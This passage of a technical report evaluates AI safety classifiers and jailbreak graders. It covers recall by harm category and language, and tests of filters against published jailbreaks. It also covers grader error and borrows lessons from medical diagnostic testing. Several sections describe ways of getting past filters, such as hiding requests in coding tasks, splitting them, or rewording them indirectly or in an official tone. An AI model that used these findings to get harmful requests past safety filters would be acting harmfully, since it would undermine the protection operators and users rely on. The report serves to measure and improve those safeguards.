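| Child sexual exploitation (33) | 72.5% | 75.8% | 39.4% | 70.8% | 87.9% |
| Hate (42) | 65.0% | 62.5% | 4.8% | 78.3% | 90.5% |
| Weapons of mass destruction (63) | 47.5% | 65.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% | 87.3% |
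| Intellectual property (69) | 42.5% | 65.0% | 42.0% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| All 12 categories (610 of 1,440) | 57.6% | 65.3% | 23.4% | 84.7% | 89.0% |

Llama Guard 4 caught four of the 33 harmful replies about sex-related crimes. Its recall there is the second lowest of its 12 categories, but its accuracy is the second highest. In child sexual exploitation, Llama Guard 4 is five points more accurate than Qwen3Guard, even though it missed more harm, catching 13 harmful replies to Qwen3Guard's 29. Qwen3Guard flagged 31 of the 87 safe replies, compared with nine for Llama Guard 4, which makes it less accurate than both Llama Guard 4 and the program that calls everything safe.

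Recall varies more across categories for Llama Guard 4 (5% to 42%) than for Qwen3Guard (81% to 100%). Each category has only 33 to 69 harmful replies, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. For example, Llama Guard 4's 12.1% recall on sex-related crimes has a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 27%, though even the upper end is far below Qwen3Guard's result.

All these recalls are probably too high because of how Abdelnasser and colleagues chose the replies. To get enough harmful ones, they aimed for about half the sample to be replies that at least one of three classifiers had flagged. Most replies in the full set drew no flags, so the sample underrepresents harmful replies that all three classifiers missed. This sampling also favours Qwen3Guard, which flags far more replies than the others because Abdelnasser and colleagues counted its "controversial" label as a flag.

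A majority vote of the three classifiers caught 28.5% of the harmful replies. PolyGuard caught only 6.7%, so it and Llama Guard 4 often outvoted Qwen3Guard. The vote's accuracy was 67.8%, higher than that of PolyGuard or Llama Guard 4, so the vote could look like a modest improvement.

### Language

*SalamahBench* includes prompts in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and in five regional varieties. But the chatbots wrote 98.5% of the labelled replies in the standard language. The experts' labels can therefore be used to compare how the classifiers handle different harms in Arabic, but not different varieties of the language.

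Abdelnasser and colleagues also gave all the prompts to Qwen 3.8 27B, a multilingual chatbot. When the prompts changed from standard to Moroccan Arabic, the share of replies that Llama Guard 4 flagged rose from 0.3% to 3.0%, while the share that PolyGuard flagged fell from 1.0% to 0.5%. Both classifiers scored the same replies, so at least one of them is misleading about how the language affects safety. Without human labels for that chatbot's replies, we can't tell which one.

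Classifiers can score higher outside English. In *TRACE*, 17 of the 18 classifiers had a higher F1 in Chinese than in English, on both prompts and final replies. Llama Guard 4 was the exception, with 57.4% on Chinese prompts and 69.1% on English ones. A larger share of harmful items in the Chinese half could raise F1 even if the classifiers were equally good in both languages. Chinese is also one of the best-represented languages in training data, so this result is weak evidence about languages such as Zulu.

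Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, covered 13 language settings. They used language models to extract safety rules from 17 regulatory documents, each in its original language, and to write queries that break each rule. They then had the harmful queries reworded to sound like professional or administrative inquiries, with details from the relevant country. The recalls below pool all the languages:

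| Classifier | Plain queries | Reworded queries |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94% | 72% |
| PolyGuard | 67% | 21% |
| Nemotron-8B | 59% | 14% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 44% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% | 3% |

Only gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each query, which gave it a large advantage. Some of the rules concern how companies develop and run AI systems, and most classifiers have no category for these. That helps explain the low recall on plain queries, but it explains the further drop on reworded queries less well, because those queries break the same rules.

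False-positive rates also fell on the reworded queries, from 22% to 2% for PolyGuard and from 6% to zero for Qwen3Guard-8B. The classifiers seem to score any text in an official tone as safer, so a lower threshold for such text might recover some of the lost recall.

Zhao and colleagues report scores by language only for their own classifier, BabelGuard-7B. Its F1 on reworded queries varies little, from 88% in French to 93% in Portuguese. But BabelGuard's training queries were written in the same way and in the same 13 settings as the test queries, so its scores are a poor guide to classifiers trained mainly on English. *BABELSAFE* provides much stronger evidence that wording affects classifier performance than that language does.

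### Requests the chatbot would answer

Chatbots refuse many harmful requests without any filter. If the chatbot would refuse a request, a prompt filter that also blocks it has not prevented a harmful answer. Suppose a chatbot refuses 80% of the harmful requests in a test set and answers the rest:

| | Share of harmful requests | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on requests the chatbot refuses | 80% | 98% | 60% |
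| Recall on requests it answers | 20% | 58% | 90% |
| Overall recall | | 90% | 66% |
| Harmful answers per 1,000 requests | | 84 | 20 |

Without a filter, the chatbot would give 200 harmful answers. Filter 1 has a much higher overall recall than filter 2, but it lets through more than four times as many harmful answers. Filter 1 adds protection only on the requests the chatbot would answer, where its recall is 58%. The pooled score hides this because those requests are a small subgroup, like the disguised requests in the earlier example.

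Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the two recalls separately. The test used the open chatbot Gemma-4-31B and 647 harmful requests from three public datasets. Each request had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Language models checked that all three asked for the same thing, and two people confirmed it. Karne sampled eight replies to each version and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied.

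The chatbot answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne graded the answers against the original request, because answering a more mildly worded one may seem reasonable. Of the 344 requests that the chatbot refused when blunt but answered in a softer version, 297 (86%) got at least one answer that both automated graders rated harmful.

Karne tested seven classifiers, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The last three read Gemma's activations. The table gives their results on the indirect requests:

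| Classifier | AUROC | Overall recall | Recall on refused requests (307) | Recall on answered requests (340) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 0.86 | 59% | 63% | 55% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 54% | 63% | 47% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.85 | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.70 | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 45% | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 44% | 66% | 24% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 43% | 67% | 21% |

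All seven classifiers do worse on the requests that the chatbot answers. The attention probe, which learns which words to focus on, has the highest recall on refused requests but catches only 22% of the answered ones. It beats Qwen3Guard on AUROC and overall recall, but Qwen3Guard catches slightly more of the answered requests. The other two classifiers that read activations also have higher overall recall than Qwen3Guard but catch fewer of the answered requests. These differences are only two to five points, but they show that the reversal in the filter example can happen with real classifiers.

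Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions but only 4% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, so a test with openly worded requests would not reveal how often it misses the indirect ones. Of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in a softer version, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 and Llama Guard 3 missed 321. Allowing more false alarms helped, but at a false-positive rate of 10%, the four text-only classifiers still missed more than a third of those 344 requests on average.

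Both the chatbot and the classifiers seem to judge harm partly by how openly a request states it. To test this in Qwen3Guard, Karne measured how its activations changed on average between indirect and blunt versions of a request. Adding that change to the activations for indirect requests, without altering the text, raised the share Qwen3Guard flagged of requests the chatbot answered from 26% to 100%. A change computed from harmless requests worked nearly as well, so the classifier was reacting to bluntness as well as to harm. Training Qwen3Guard on all three wordings of both harmful and harmless requests raised its recall on answered requests from 24% to 89%.

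Karne argues that catching a request the chatbot would refuse adds nothing. That is true for the single request, but operators can use flagged requests to find and ban abusive accounts. The filter also serves as a backup if an attacker later finds a way around the refusal. Recall on answered requests is therefore the better measure of how much a filter reduces harmful answers, but it leaves out these other benefits.

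This measure depends on both the filter and the chatbot. If the operator updates the chatbot, the set of requests it answers changes, and the filter's recall on that set can change too. A chatbot that refuses most harmful requests also leaves few to test. Gemma answered only 60 of the 647 requests when they kept their original wording from the three datasets.

### Filters and chatbots tested together

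Tests of chatbots without filters count jailbreaks that a filter would have stopped. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested chatbots and filters together. They applied nine published jailbreak methods to 417 harmful requests and ran six filters on the prompts and five of them on the replies as well. They conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every method, so earlier work may have overestimated how well jailbreaks succeed in practice.

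The single filters, however, were very uneven. The table shows the share of attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, that each filter missed. For filters that check both the prompt and the reply, an attack counts as missed only if neither check caught it.

| Attack | OpenAI Moderation | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard | InjecGuard | GradSafe | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request hidden inside a coding task | 81% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
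| Request split into smaller parts | 34% | 26% | 0% | 66% | 77% | 3% |
| Request reworded and placed in a scenario | 35% | 5% | 1% | 8% | 99% | 0% |
| Prompt refined by another language model | 34% | 10% | 0% | 58% | 14% | 1% |
| Request with an added ending | 21% | 6% | 0% | 82% | 6% | 1% |

GradSafe, which examines how a harmful prompt would change a language model's weights in training, missed between 6% and 100% of attacks, depending on the attack method. InjecGuard, a prompt-injection detector, did best on the coding tasks that GradSafe missed completely and worst on the added endings that GradSafe mostly caught. OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning model o3 was far more consistent, missing at most 9% of attacks for any of the nine methods on any of the five open chatbots.

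These shares count every attack prompt, including those that failed to produce a harmful reply. The OpenAI filter missed 81% of the requests hidden in coding tasks, but only 12% of all such requests got Vicuna to give a harmful answer, so at most 12% could have succeeded against the filter and Vicuna together. A filter might also catch most of the failed attacks and miss the successful ones, as in Karne's experiment, and these shares would not show it.

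Prompt Guard's near-perfect results are also hard to interpret without its false-positive rate. In Fomin's test, its successor caught just under half of the jailbreaks while flagging 0.4% of harmless prompts. Xin and colleagues included 417 harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones and concluded that the filters still need a better balance between recall and precision.

The five comparisons of attacks and wording show that a classifier's recall on one kind of harmful request poorly predicts its recall on another. Llama Guard's recall was 97.4% on plain requests but lower on jailbreaks, and PolyGuard ranked first in *TRACE* but not on encoded prompts. Because the ranking of the classifiers also changed with the kind of request, an operator can't fix this by picking the one with the best pooled score.

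The studies conflict on whether combining filters solves the problem. Xin and colleagues count an attack method as detectable if any one of six filters catches it, but an operator who ran all six would also get all six filters' false alarms. Karne accounted for false alarms. Flagging a request when either of two classifiers flagged it reduced missed requests from 153 to 108 but raised the false-positive rate to 1.8%. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. When Karne held each pair to a false-positive rate of 1%, no pair that flagged on either score beat the best single classifier. Using all seven classifiers at that rate was worse, with 184 misses.

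Combining filters is more promising when they detect different things. Fomin's figures imply that flagging a request whenever either Llama Guard or Prompt Guard flags it would catch at least 97.4% of the plain requests and between 48.5% and 77.4% of the jailbreaks, with a false-positive rate of at most 3.4%. Compared with Llama Guard alone, that is at least 20 points more jailbreaks caught and at most 0.4 points more false positives. Combining Karne's classifiers helped little because they tended to miss the same softly worded requests. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 missed requests together more often than chance would predict.

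The type of attack explains much of the remaining disagreement. The jailbreaks that Xin and colleagues tested often contain obvious signs, such as odd code or an elaborate scenario, which a filter can learn to recognise. Karne's indirect requests are ordinary sentences. Filters may therefore stop most published jailbreaks and still miss a harmful question asked politely.

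## When the grader of jailbreak success is itself uneven

Attack success rates depend on graders' judgments of which attacks succeeded, and language models also supply the labels for some classifier tests, such as *TRACE*. If a grader makes more mistakes on one kind of attack than on another, those errors can look like a difference between the attacks.

People used to do more of the grading. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ranked human annotation third among the methods in use and attributed its decline to the time and money it takes.

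### The observed success rate

For a grader, recall is measured on real successes and the false-positive rate on failed attempts. Together they give

observed success rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Suppose a jailbreak works 2% of the time, and the grader has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. The observed success rate is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.058 = 7.5%, and three quarters of the recorded successes are actually failed attempts. The best of the six graders that Mu compared had about these error rates on one dataset.

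If the grader's error rates are the same for every attack and its recall exceeds its false-positive rate, the attacks stay in the right order, but the ratios between their success rates shrink. With this grader, a jailbreak that works 20% of the time has an observed rate of 22.6%, only three times that of the first jailbreak, although it works ten times as often. Dividing every chatbot's rate by that of a reference system, as MLCommons does for its grades, does not restore the true ratios.

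Many attacks repeat a request and are scored as successful if the grader flags any of the replies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false success in K failed attempts as 1 − (1 − f)^K, where f is the grader's false-positive rate, assuming its errors are independent. With a false-positive rate of 5.8%, the chance is 45% for ten attempts and 95% for 50. Errors on similar replies tend to occur together, so the real figures are probably lower.

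*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where uneven grading may have affected how attacks ranked. Best-of-N, an attack that can send thousands of slightly altered copies of a request, had the highest observed success rate of the attacks compared. It came last when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the grader's precision on that attack.

### How uneven errors distort comparisons

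Suppose a grader has 60% recall and a 2% false-positive rate on role-play attacks, but 90% recall and a 12% false-positive rate on cipher attacks. It might label some harmful role-play answers as harmless fiction and some garbled cipher replies as harmful.

| True rate: role-play | True rate: cipher | Observed: role-play | Observed: cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 7.8% | 19.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 13.6% | 19.8% |
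| 30% | 10% | 19.4% | 19.8% |

In the first row, the grader creates a false difference. In the second, it reverses the ranking of the attacks, and in the third, it hides a threefold difference.

A grader can be equally accurate on two chatbots and still make equal jailbreak success rates look different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example of two chatbots that each produce harmful replies to half of the attacks. The grader is 80% accurate on both, but the observed success rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the grader catches 90% of the first chatbot's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. They also cite an earlier report that graders often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other chatbots.

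Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measured a grader's errors by type of harm. They work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and used the grader to test how well leading chatbots resist jailbreaks. Their team labelled 600 replies by hand:

| Domain | Successes the grader missed | Failures it counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20 of 60 (33%) | 0 of 20 |
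| Explosives | 14 of 52 (27%) | 1 of 85 (1%) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11 of 48 (23%) | 2 of 91 (2%) |
| Chemistry | 8 of 42 (19%) | 5 of 66 (8%) |
| Cyber | 5 of 44 (11%) | 0 of 92 |

The leaderboard counts a jailbreak as universal in a domain if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests there. If the grader missed a third of the successes in biology and 11% in cyber, a jailbreak that worked on every request in both domains would score about 67% in biology and 89% in cyber, so it would count as universal only in cyber. However, ten jailbreaks reached 75% in biology on Grok 4.3, so the grader probably misses fewer successes for some jailbreaks than for others.

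Timm and colleagues argue that these errors do not affect the comparison between chatbots. The similar miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro (25%) and Grok 4.3 (23%) support that claim, but comparisons between domains are less reliable.

### Six graders on the same replies

Mu compared six graders on two sets of human-labelled replies. The first has 400 replies from four chatbots under five attacks, including refusals. The second has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks, with refusals removed. Five of the graders need a language model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that differences in their results would reflect their methods.

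JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, did best on both sets. Its accuracy was 92.3% on the first and 95.2% on the second. The second set contains 73 successes and 257 failures, so a program that always answered "failed" would be right 77.9% of the time. The counts below follow from Mu's percentages:

| Grader | Accuracy | Successes found (of 73) | False successes (of 257) | Precision |
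|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 67 | 10 | 87.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 65 | 15 | 81.3% |
| JailbreakBench judge | 85.5% | 55 | 30 | 64.7% |
| Always "failed" | 77.9% | 0 | 0 | none |

More than a third of the jailbreak attempts that the JailbreakBench judge counted as successes had failed. The success rate it measured, 26%, is still close to the true 22% because the 18 successes it missed partly offset the 30 failures it counted as successes. These errors would not cancel for a weaker attack. With the same error rates, an attack that works 2% of the time would appear to work 13% of the time.

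JADES's developers built the first dataset, and the developers of another grader, JailMeter, built the second. JADES's lead on the second is therefore the stronger evidence in its favour. Mu wanted to check whether the graders are consistent across attack families but reports only totals for each dataset, so even 95.2% accuracy could hide a family on which JADES does badly.

### Classifiers that overcount and chat models that undercount

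The choice of grader can change the result far more than this. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four graders on 596 replies: the HarmBench classifier, which was trained for grading, and three small chat models. Three people had labelled each reply, and at least two of them called it harmful in 45% of cases. The last column is calculated from Gao's other figures.

| Grader | Recall | Precision | Observed success rate |
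|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3% |

Gao concludes that the classifier flags too much and the chat models miss too much. The difference is clearer in recall than in precision, where Phi-3.5-mini scores slightly lower than the classifier. The chat models were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions. Mu's results show that a larger chat model with a more structured method can do much better.

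The chat models also often changed their verdict when Gao added a refusal sentence before an otherwise unchanged harmful reply. Such a grader would rate a chatbot that opens with a refusal and then complies as safer than one that simply complies.

Schwinn and colleagues report much lower accuracy for the HarmBench classifier. They collected 6,642 human labels and tested four graders on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's, compared with 90% in Gao's test. But they labelled only replies that a StrongREJECT grader had already flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals. Their results therefore measure accuracy on replies that are hard to judge, and would understate accuracy on a typical mix.

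### A grader that never reports a success

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight graders the same instructions and had them label the same replies as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. One grader, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled none of the 900 replies from Gemma-3-12B as compliance, which gave a jailbreak success rate of zero. The reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 128 of them as compliance.

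Llama-3.1-8B still agreed with the reference on 78.0% of the replies, because most were clear refusals. A program that called every reply a refusal would have agreed on 71.6%. Two other small graders, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, did use the label, but for only 8 and 51 replies, respectively.

Most of the missed successes were labelled "evasion", and the number missed varied by attack. The next table shows how many of the replies labelled compliant in the reference were also labelled compliant by each grader. The replies come from another chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B, with 100 prompts for each kind of attack.

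| Attack | Reference | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request put in the past tense | 45 | 45 | 40 | 20 |
| Request placed in a story | 26 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| Examples of compliance placed before the request | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

The reference found less than twice as many successes for the past tense as for stories, but Llama-3.3-70B confirmed 20 times as many. Qwen3-8B confirmed more successes for the examples attack than for stories, which reverses the reference's order. (It also labelled 11 other replies as compliant, across all attacks, so its full counts could differ slightly.)

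Bin Safi suggests that the wording of the instructions contributes to this. The instructions describe evasion partly as deflecting into fiction or a general overview, and a small grader may match that description to the style of a harmful story without checking its content. Bin Safi did not test this explanation by changing the instructions.

The reference grader also seems to miss successes. In a sample weighted to represent the 900 Gemma replies, human annotators put compliance at 28.2%, compared with 14.9% for the reference grader. The human estimate is based on only 89 replies, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.8% to 40.8%.

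Counting how often a grader uses each label is easy and would reveal the problem. Bin Safi includes these counts in a proposed minimum of eight items to report. A count of zero could also mean that no jailbreak worked, so someone still has to read a sample of the replies labelled as evasions.

### When people disagree about the right label

Measured error rates also depend on the people who provide the reference labels. Timm and colleagues had a second person label a fifth of their replies. The two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers then relabelled the 84 replies on which the grader and the human label differed, without seeing either verdict. This changed 18 of the human labels.

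The review changed the results most for GPT-5.5. The first labels marked five replies as successes, and the grader had missed all five, a miss rate of 100%. On review, all five turned out to be failures, so the grader had been right. When successes are rare, a few labelling mistakes can determine the measured miss rate. The team did not review replies on which the person and the grader agreed, and both could have been wrong about some of those, so the corrected error rates may understate the grader's errors.

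People can agree on a verdict but disagree on the reasons for it. When Maple and colleagues had nine people label the same 40 replies, the agreement score was 0.88 on whether a reply broke the rules, but only 0.54 on whether it presented the harmful act as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave practical help. Only one person labelled the other 819 replies in the set, so agreement on those is unknown.

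Some disagreement comes from different definitions of success. Schwinn and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if the chatbot went along with the request, even if its instructions would not work. Timm and colleagues required usable detail, which for technical requests had to be specific enough for an expert to check. The same grader can look accurate by one definition and inaccurate by the other.

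Bin Safi had to decide how to label a reply that explains how to protect card data when the user asked how to steal it. Counting such replies as evasions, along with two other labelling decisions, raised the share of replies that Claude Opus 5 labelled as something other than a refusal from 42.3% to 58.7%. The share labelled as compliance stayed at about 22%. Studies that treat every non-refusal as a success are therefore much more sensitive to such decisions than studies that count only compliance.

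### Correcting the rate with human audits

If people label a sample of replies from each subgroup, researchers can estimate the grader's error rates there and solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the last row of the role-play and cipher example, this gives (19.4 − 2) / (60 − 2) = 30% for role-play and (19.8 − 12) / (90 − 12) = 10% for ciphers, which are the true rates. Using the average error rates for both attacks would give 18% and 19%, hiding the difference.

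Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the grader's precision. This works for the HarmBench classifier on Gao's data, where it turns 53% into 44%, close to the true 45%. As Gao notes, it cannot recover successes that a grader missed, so Qwen2.5-7B's 8% stays at 8%. Precision also falls when successes are rarer. On an attack that works 2% of the time, the classifier's error rates would give an observed rate of 17.6%, and multiplying by the same precision would only lower it to 14.7%.

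The full formula fails if the error rates come from replies unlike the ones being graded. In the MLCommons benchmark, the grader wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe replies in the human-labelled set and missed 16.4% of the harmful ones. With those error rates, the observed rate would be at least 37.9% even if no attack worked. But the benchmark's observed rate under attack was 18.7%, and the formula converts that to a true rate of −42%. The labelled set also contained no replies to two of the attacks that MLCommons added later.

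A small audit can leave a grader's error rates too uncertain to pin down a jailbreak's true success rate. In biology, the FAR.AI grader made no false positives on 20 failed attempts, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from 0% to 16%. If it reported a 10% success rate for a new jailbreak and had a recall of 67%, the true rate would be 15% with no false positives and 8% with a false-positive rate of 5%. With a false-positive rate of 10% or more, the data would be consistent with a jailbreak that never works. The formula also breaks down as recall approaches the false-positive rate, because a grader that flags successes and failures equally often can't distinguish them.

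How researchers choose the audited replies matters too. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Timm and colleagues deliberately picked about equal numbers of replies that the grader had called successes and failures. About 97% of the "success" verdicts were right, but 28% of the "failure" verdicts were wrong. For a sample chosen this way, the better formula is

true rate = observed rate × precision + (1 − observed rate) × share of "failure" verdicts that are wrong

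If the grader called 10% of all attempts successes, and the audited attempts were typical of others with the same verdict, the true success rate would be 0.10 × 0.97 + 0.90 × 0.28 = 35%. The grader would then be missing 72% of the successes, compared with 24% in the audited sample. The miss rates by domain also come largely from this sample, so they could also be much higher in the full set of attempts.

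Adding graders is cheaper than adding human labels, but Schwinn and colleagues found that graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. A majority vote of Bin Safi's three small graders would also have missed most of the successes. Schwinn and colleagues also propose testing only on requests whose replies are easier to grade. Keeping the easiest 41 of their 100 requests raised the graders' average accuracy to 70%, but the resulting benchmark doesn't measure how chatbots handle the other 59.

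## What medicine learned about uneven diagnostic tests

Doctors dealt with uneven error rates long before AI developers did. Doctors evaluate a diagnostic test with the same two-by-two table that developers use for a safety classifier, except that the rows are for patients with and without a disease. The reference labels come from a reference standard, the best available way to establish who has the disease. Research since the 1970s has shown that a test's recall and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) depend on which patients take it, though many doctors treat both as fixed properties of the test.

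### The spectrum effect

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, described how a study can make a test look better than it is. Doctors had been disappointed by two tests that first looked promising, a test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some tumours release into the blood, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. They thought better study design might have prevented this. They wanted studies to include a broad range of patients with the disease and a broad range without it. If the sick patients are all seriously ill and the others are all in good health, even a poor test can tell them apart. They also wanted researchers to interpret the test and establish the true diagnosis independently, since knowing one result can influence the other.

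Researchers came to call this problem "spectrum bias", but Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum Bias or Spectrum Effect?*, proposed "spectrum effect" instead. They argued that variation in a test's performance between patients leads to bias only when researchers ignore it and apply one average to patients with a different mix of characteristics. They recommend calculating recall and specificity separately for each subgroup, as far as the number of patients allows. *Spectrum bias*, a paper on what this means for general practitioners, explains that a doctor usually needs to know how a test performs in the patient's own subgroup, but most studies pool the subgroups and report a weighted average over a broad population.

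The exercise test for coronary artery disease, which checks how a patient's heart copes with exertion, shows how large the effect can be. Doctors often summarize such a test by its likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-positive rate. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, report that the ratio was 17.0 in patients with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 and 3.8 in those with a pressure of 141 to 240. Suppose two patients, one from each group, both have a 20% chance of disease before the test, or odds of 0.25. A positive result raises the odds to 0.25 × 17.0 = 4.25 for the patient with lower blood pressure and 0.25 × 3.8 = 0.95 for the other, so their chances of disease are 81% and 49%. A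 doctor who used the same likelihood ratio for both would misjudge the chance of disease in at least one of them.

These figures come from Moons, van Es and colleagues (1997), in *Limitations of sensitivity, specificity, likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem*, who studied 295 patients with suspected coronary artery disease, 207 of whom had it. The results also differed between women and men. The last column follows from the other two:

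| | Recall | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30% | 3% | 10 |
| Men | 64% | 11% | 5.8 |

The test missed 70% of the women with the disease and 36% of the men. It also raised fewer false alarms in women, so a positive result was stronger evidence of disease in a woman than in a man. Much of the difference looks like the effect of a stricter threshold for women. A safety classifier can show the same pattern if it gives lower scores to everything in one language.

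Recall also rose with the severity of the disease. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) gives recall as 39% in patients with one diseased artery, 58% in those with two and 77% in those with three. It also describes a group of heart patients in which 52 had one diseased artery, 64 had two and 53 had three. Pooled recall for that group would be 58%. In a clinic where 70% of the heart patients had one diseased artery, 20% had two and 10% had three, pooled recall would be 47%, even though recall at each level of severity was the same. The same arithmetic applies to a safety classifier tested on two different mixtures of plain and disguised requests.

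### Why borderline cases matter

Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the effect with a simulation. Each person has a true value, such as a blood sugar level, and has the disease if that value is above a cut-off. The test measures the value with some error. A small error changes the result only for people close to the cut-off, so accuracy depends on how many borderline people are in the study.

In one version of the simulation, the true values form a single bell curve. When 20% of people have the disease, recall is 85% and specificity is 95%. In another version, most people are either clearly sick or clearly healthy. With the same share of disease, recall rises to 98% and specificity to 99%. A study can produce the second pattern by recruiting sick patients from a hospital and healthy people from the community. Safety benchmarks often create a similar split by combining openly harmful requests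 from HarmBench with office emails from Enron.

Usher-Smith and colleagues also describe a hypothetical doctor considering a new test for bacterial infection. One study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found 97% recall and 97% specificity. Another tested the general population and found 72% recall and 92% specificity. If 10% of the doctor's patients with cold symptoms have a bacterial infection, the first study implies that a positive result is right 78% of the time, and the second implies 50%. Adjusting the first study's results only for the lower share of infected patients would therefore leave the doctor far too confident in the test.

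### Variation with prevalence and care setting

Prevalence is the share of tested people who have the disease, like the share of harmful examples in a safety benchmark. Recall is calculated only from people with the disease, so prevalence cannot affect it directly. But patients in a high-prevalence study may also be sicker, or differ in other ways that affect recall.

In *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) analyzed 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. They divided the studies in each meta-analysis into four groups by prevalence. The odds of detecting a sick person were 1.47 times as high in the highest-prevalence group as in the lowest, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. At those ratios, a test with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate in the lowest group would have about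 85% recall and about a 19% false-positive rate in the highest.

The usual explanation is referral. General practitioners send patients with clear symptoms to specialists, so specialists' patients are more likely to have the disease, and those who have it are easier to diagnose. The patients without the disease have similar symptoms from other causes, which lead to more false alarms. By this reasoning, a test should have lower recall and fewer false alarms before referral than after it.

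Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, found no test that followed this pattern. They compared results before and after referral for 13 tests, using 156 studies:

| Before referral, compared with after | Tests |
|---|---|
| Higher recall, lower specificity | 7 |
| Higher recall, higher specificity | 2 |
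| Lower recall, lower specificity | 4 |
| Lower recall, higher specificity (the expected pattern) | 0 |

Fits of coughing, as a sign of whooping cough, had a recall 30 points higher before referral than after, while ultrasound for sinusitis had a recall 22 points lower. Chance may account for some of these differences. Of the seven symptoms and signs in the study, only loss of smell in Covid-19 had confidence intervals that did not overlap between the two settings. Vijfschagt and colleagues also suggest that general practitioners may count doubtful signs as positive when missing a disease such as cancer would be serious, which amounts to using a lower threshold.

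The two studies can both be right, because Murad and colleagues estimated an average over hundreds of meta-analyses, and single tests can depart from that average in either direction. Prevalence is also an imperfect stand-in for care setting, because some infections, such as influenza, were more common among patients tested before referral. No general formula therefore converts a test's accuracy in one setting into its accuracy in another. Similarly, an operator of a safety classifier may know that live traffic contains fewer harmful prompts than a benchmark, but cannot infer from this whether recall will be higher or lower on live traffic.

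### What STARD asks researchers to report

In 2003, a group of researchers and journal editors published the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, or STARD, a checklist of what every study of a diagnostic test should report. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, updated it to 30 items. The purpose is to let readers judge whether a study is biased and whether its results apply to their own patients. Seven parts of the list bear directly on pooled scores:

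| Item | What researchers should report | Equivalent for a safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 6–9 | Who could take part, and how, where and when the researchers found them | Where the prompts came from, who wrote them and when, and which ones the testers left out |
| 12 | The threshold, the reason for it, and whether they chose it in advance | The same |
| 15 | How they counted results that were neither positive nor negative | How they counted labels such as "controversial" |
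| 17 | Any analyses of how accuracy varies, and which of them they planned | Results by attack form, harm category or language |
| 21a | How severe the disease was in those who had it | How disguised the harmful requests were |
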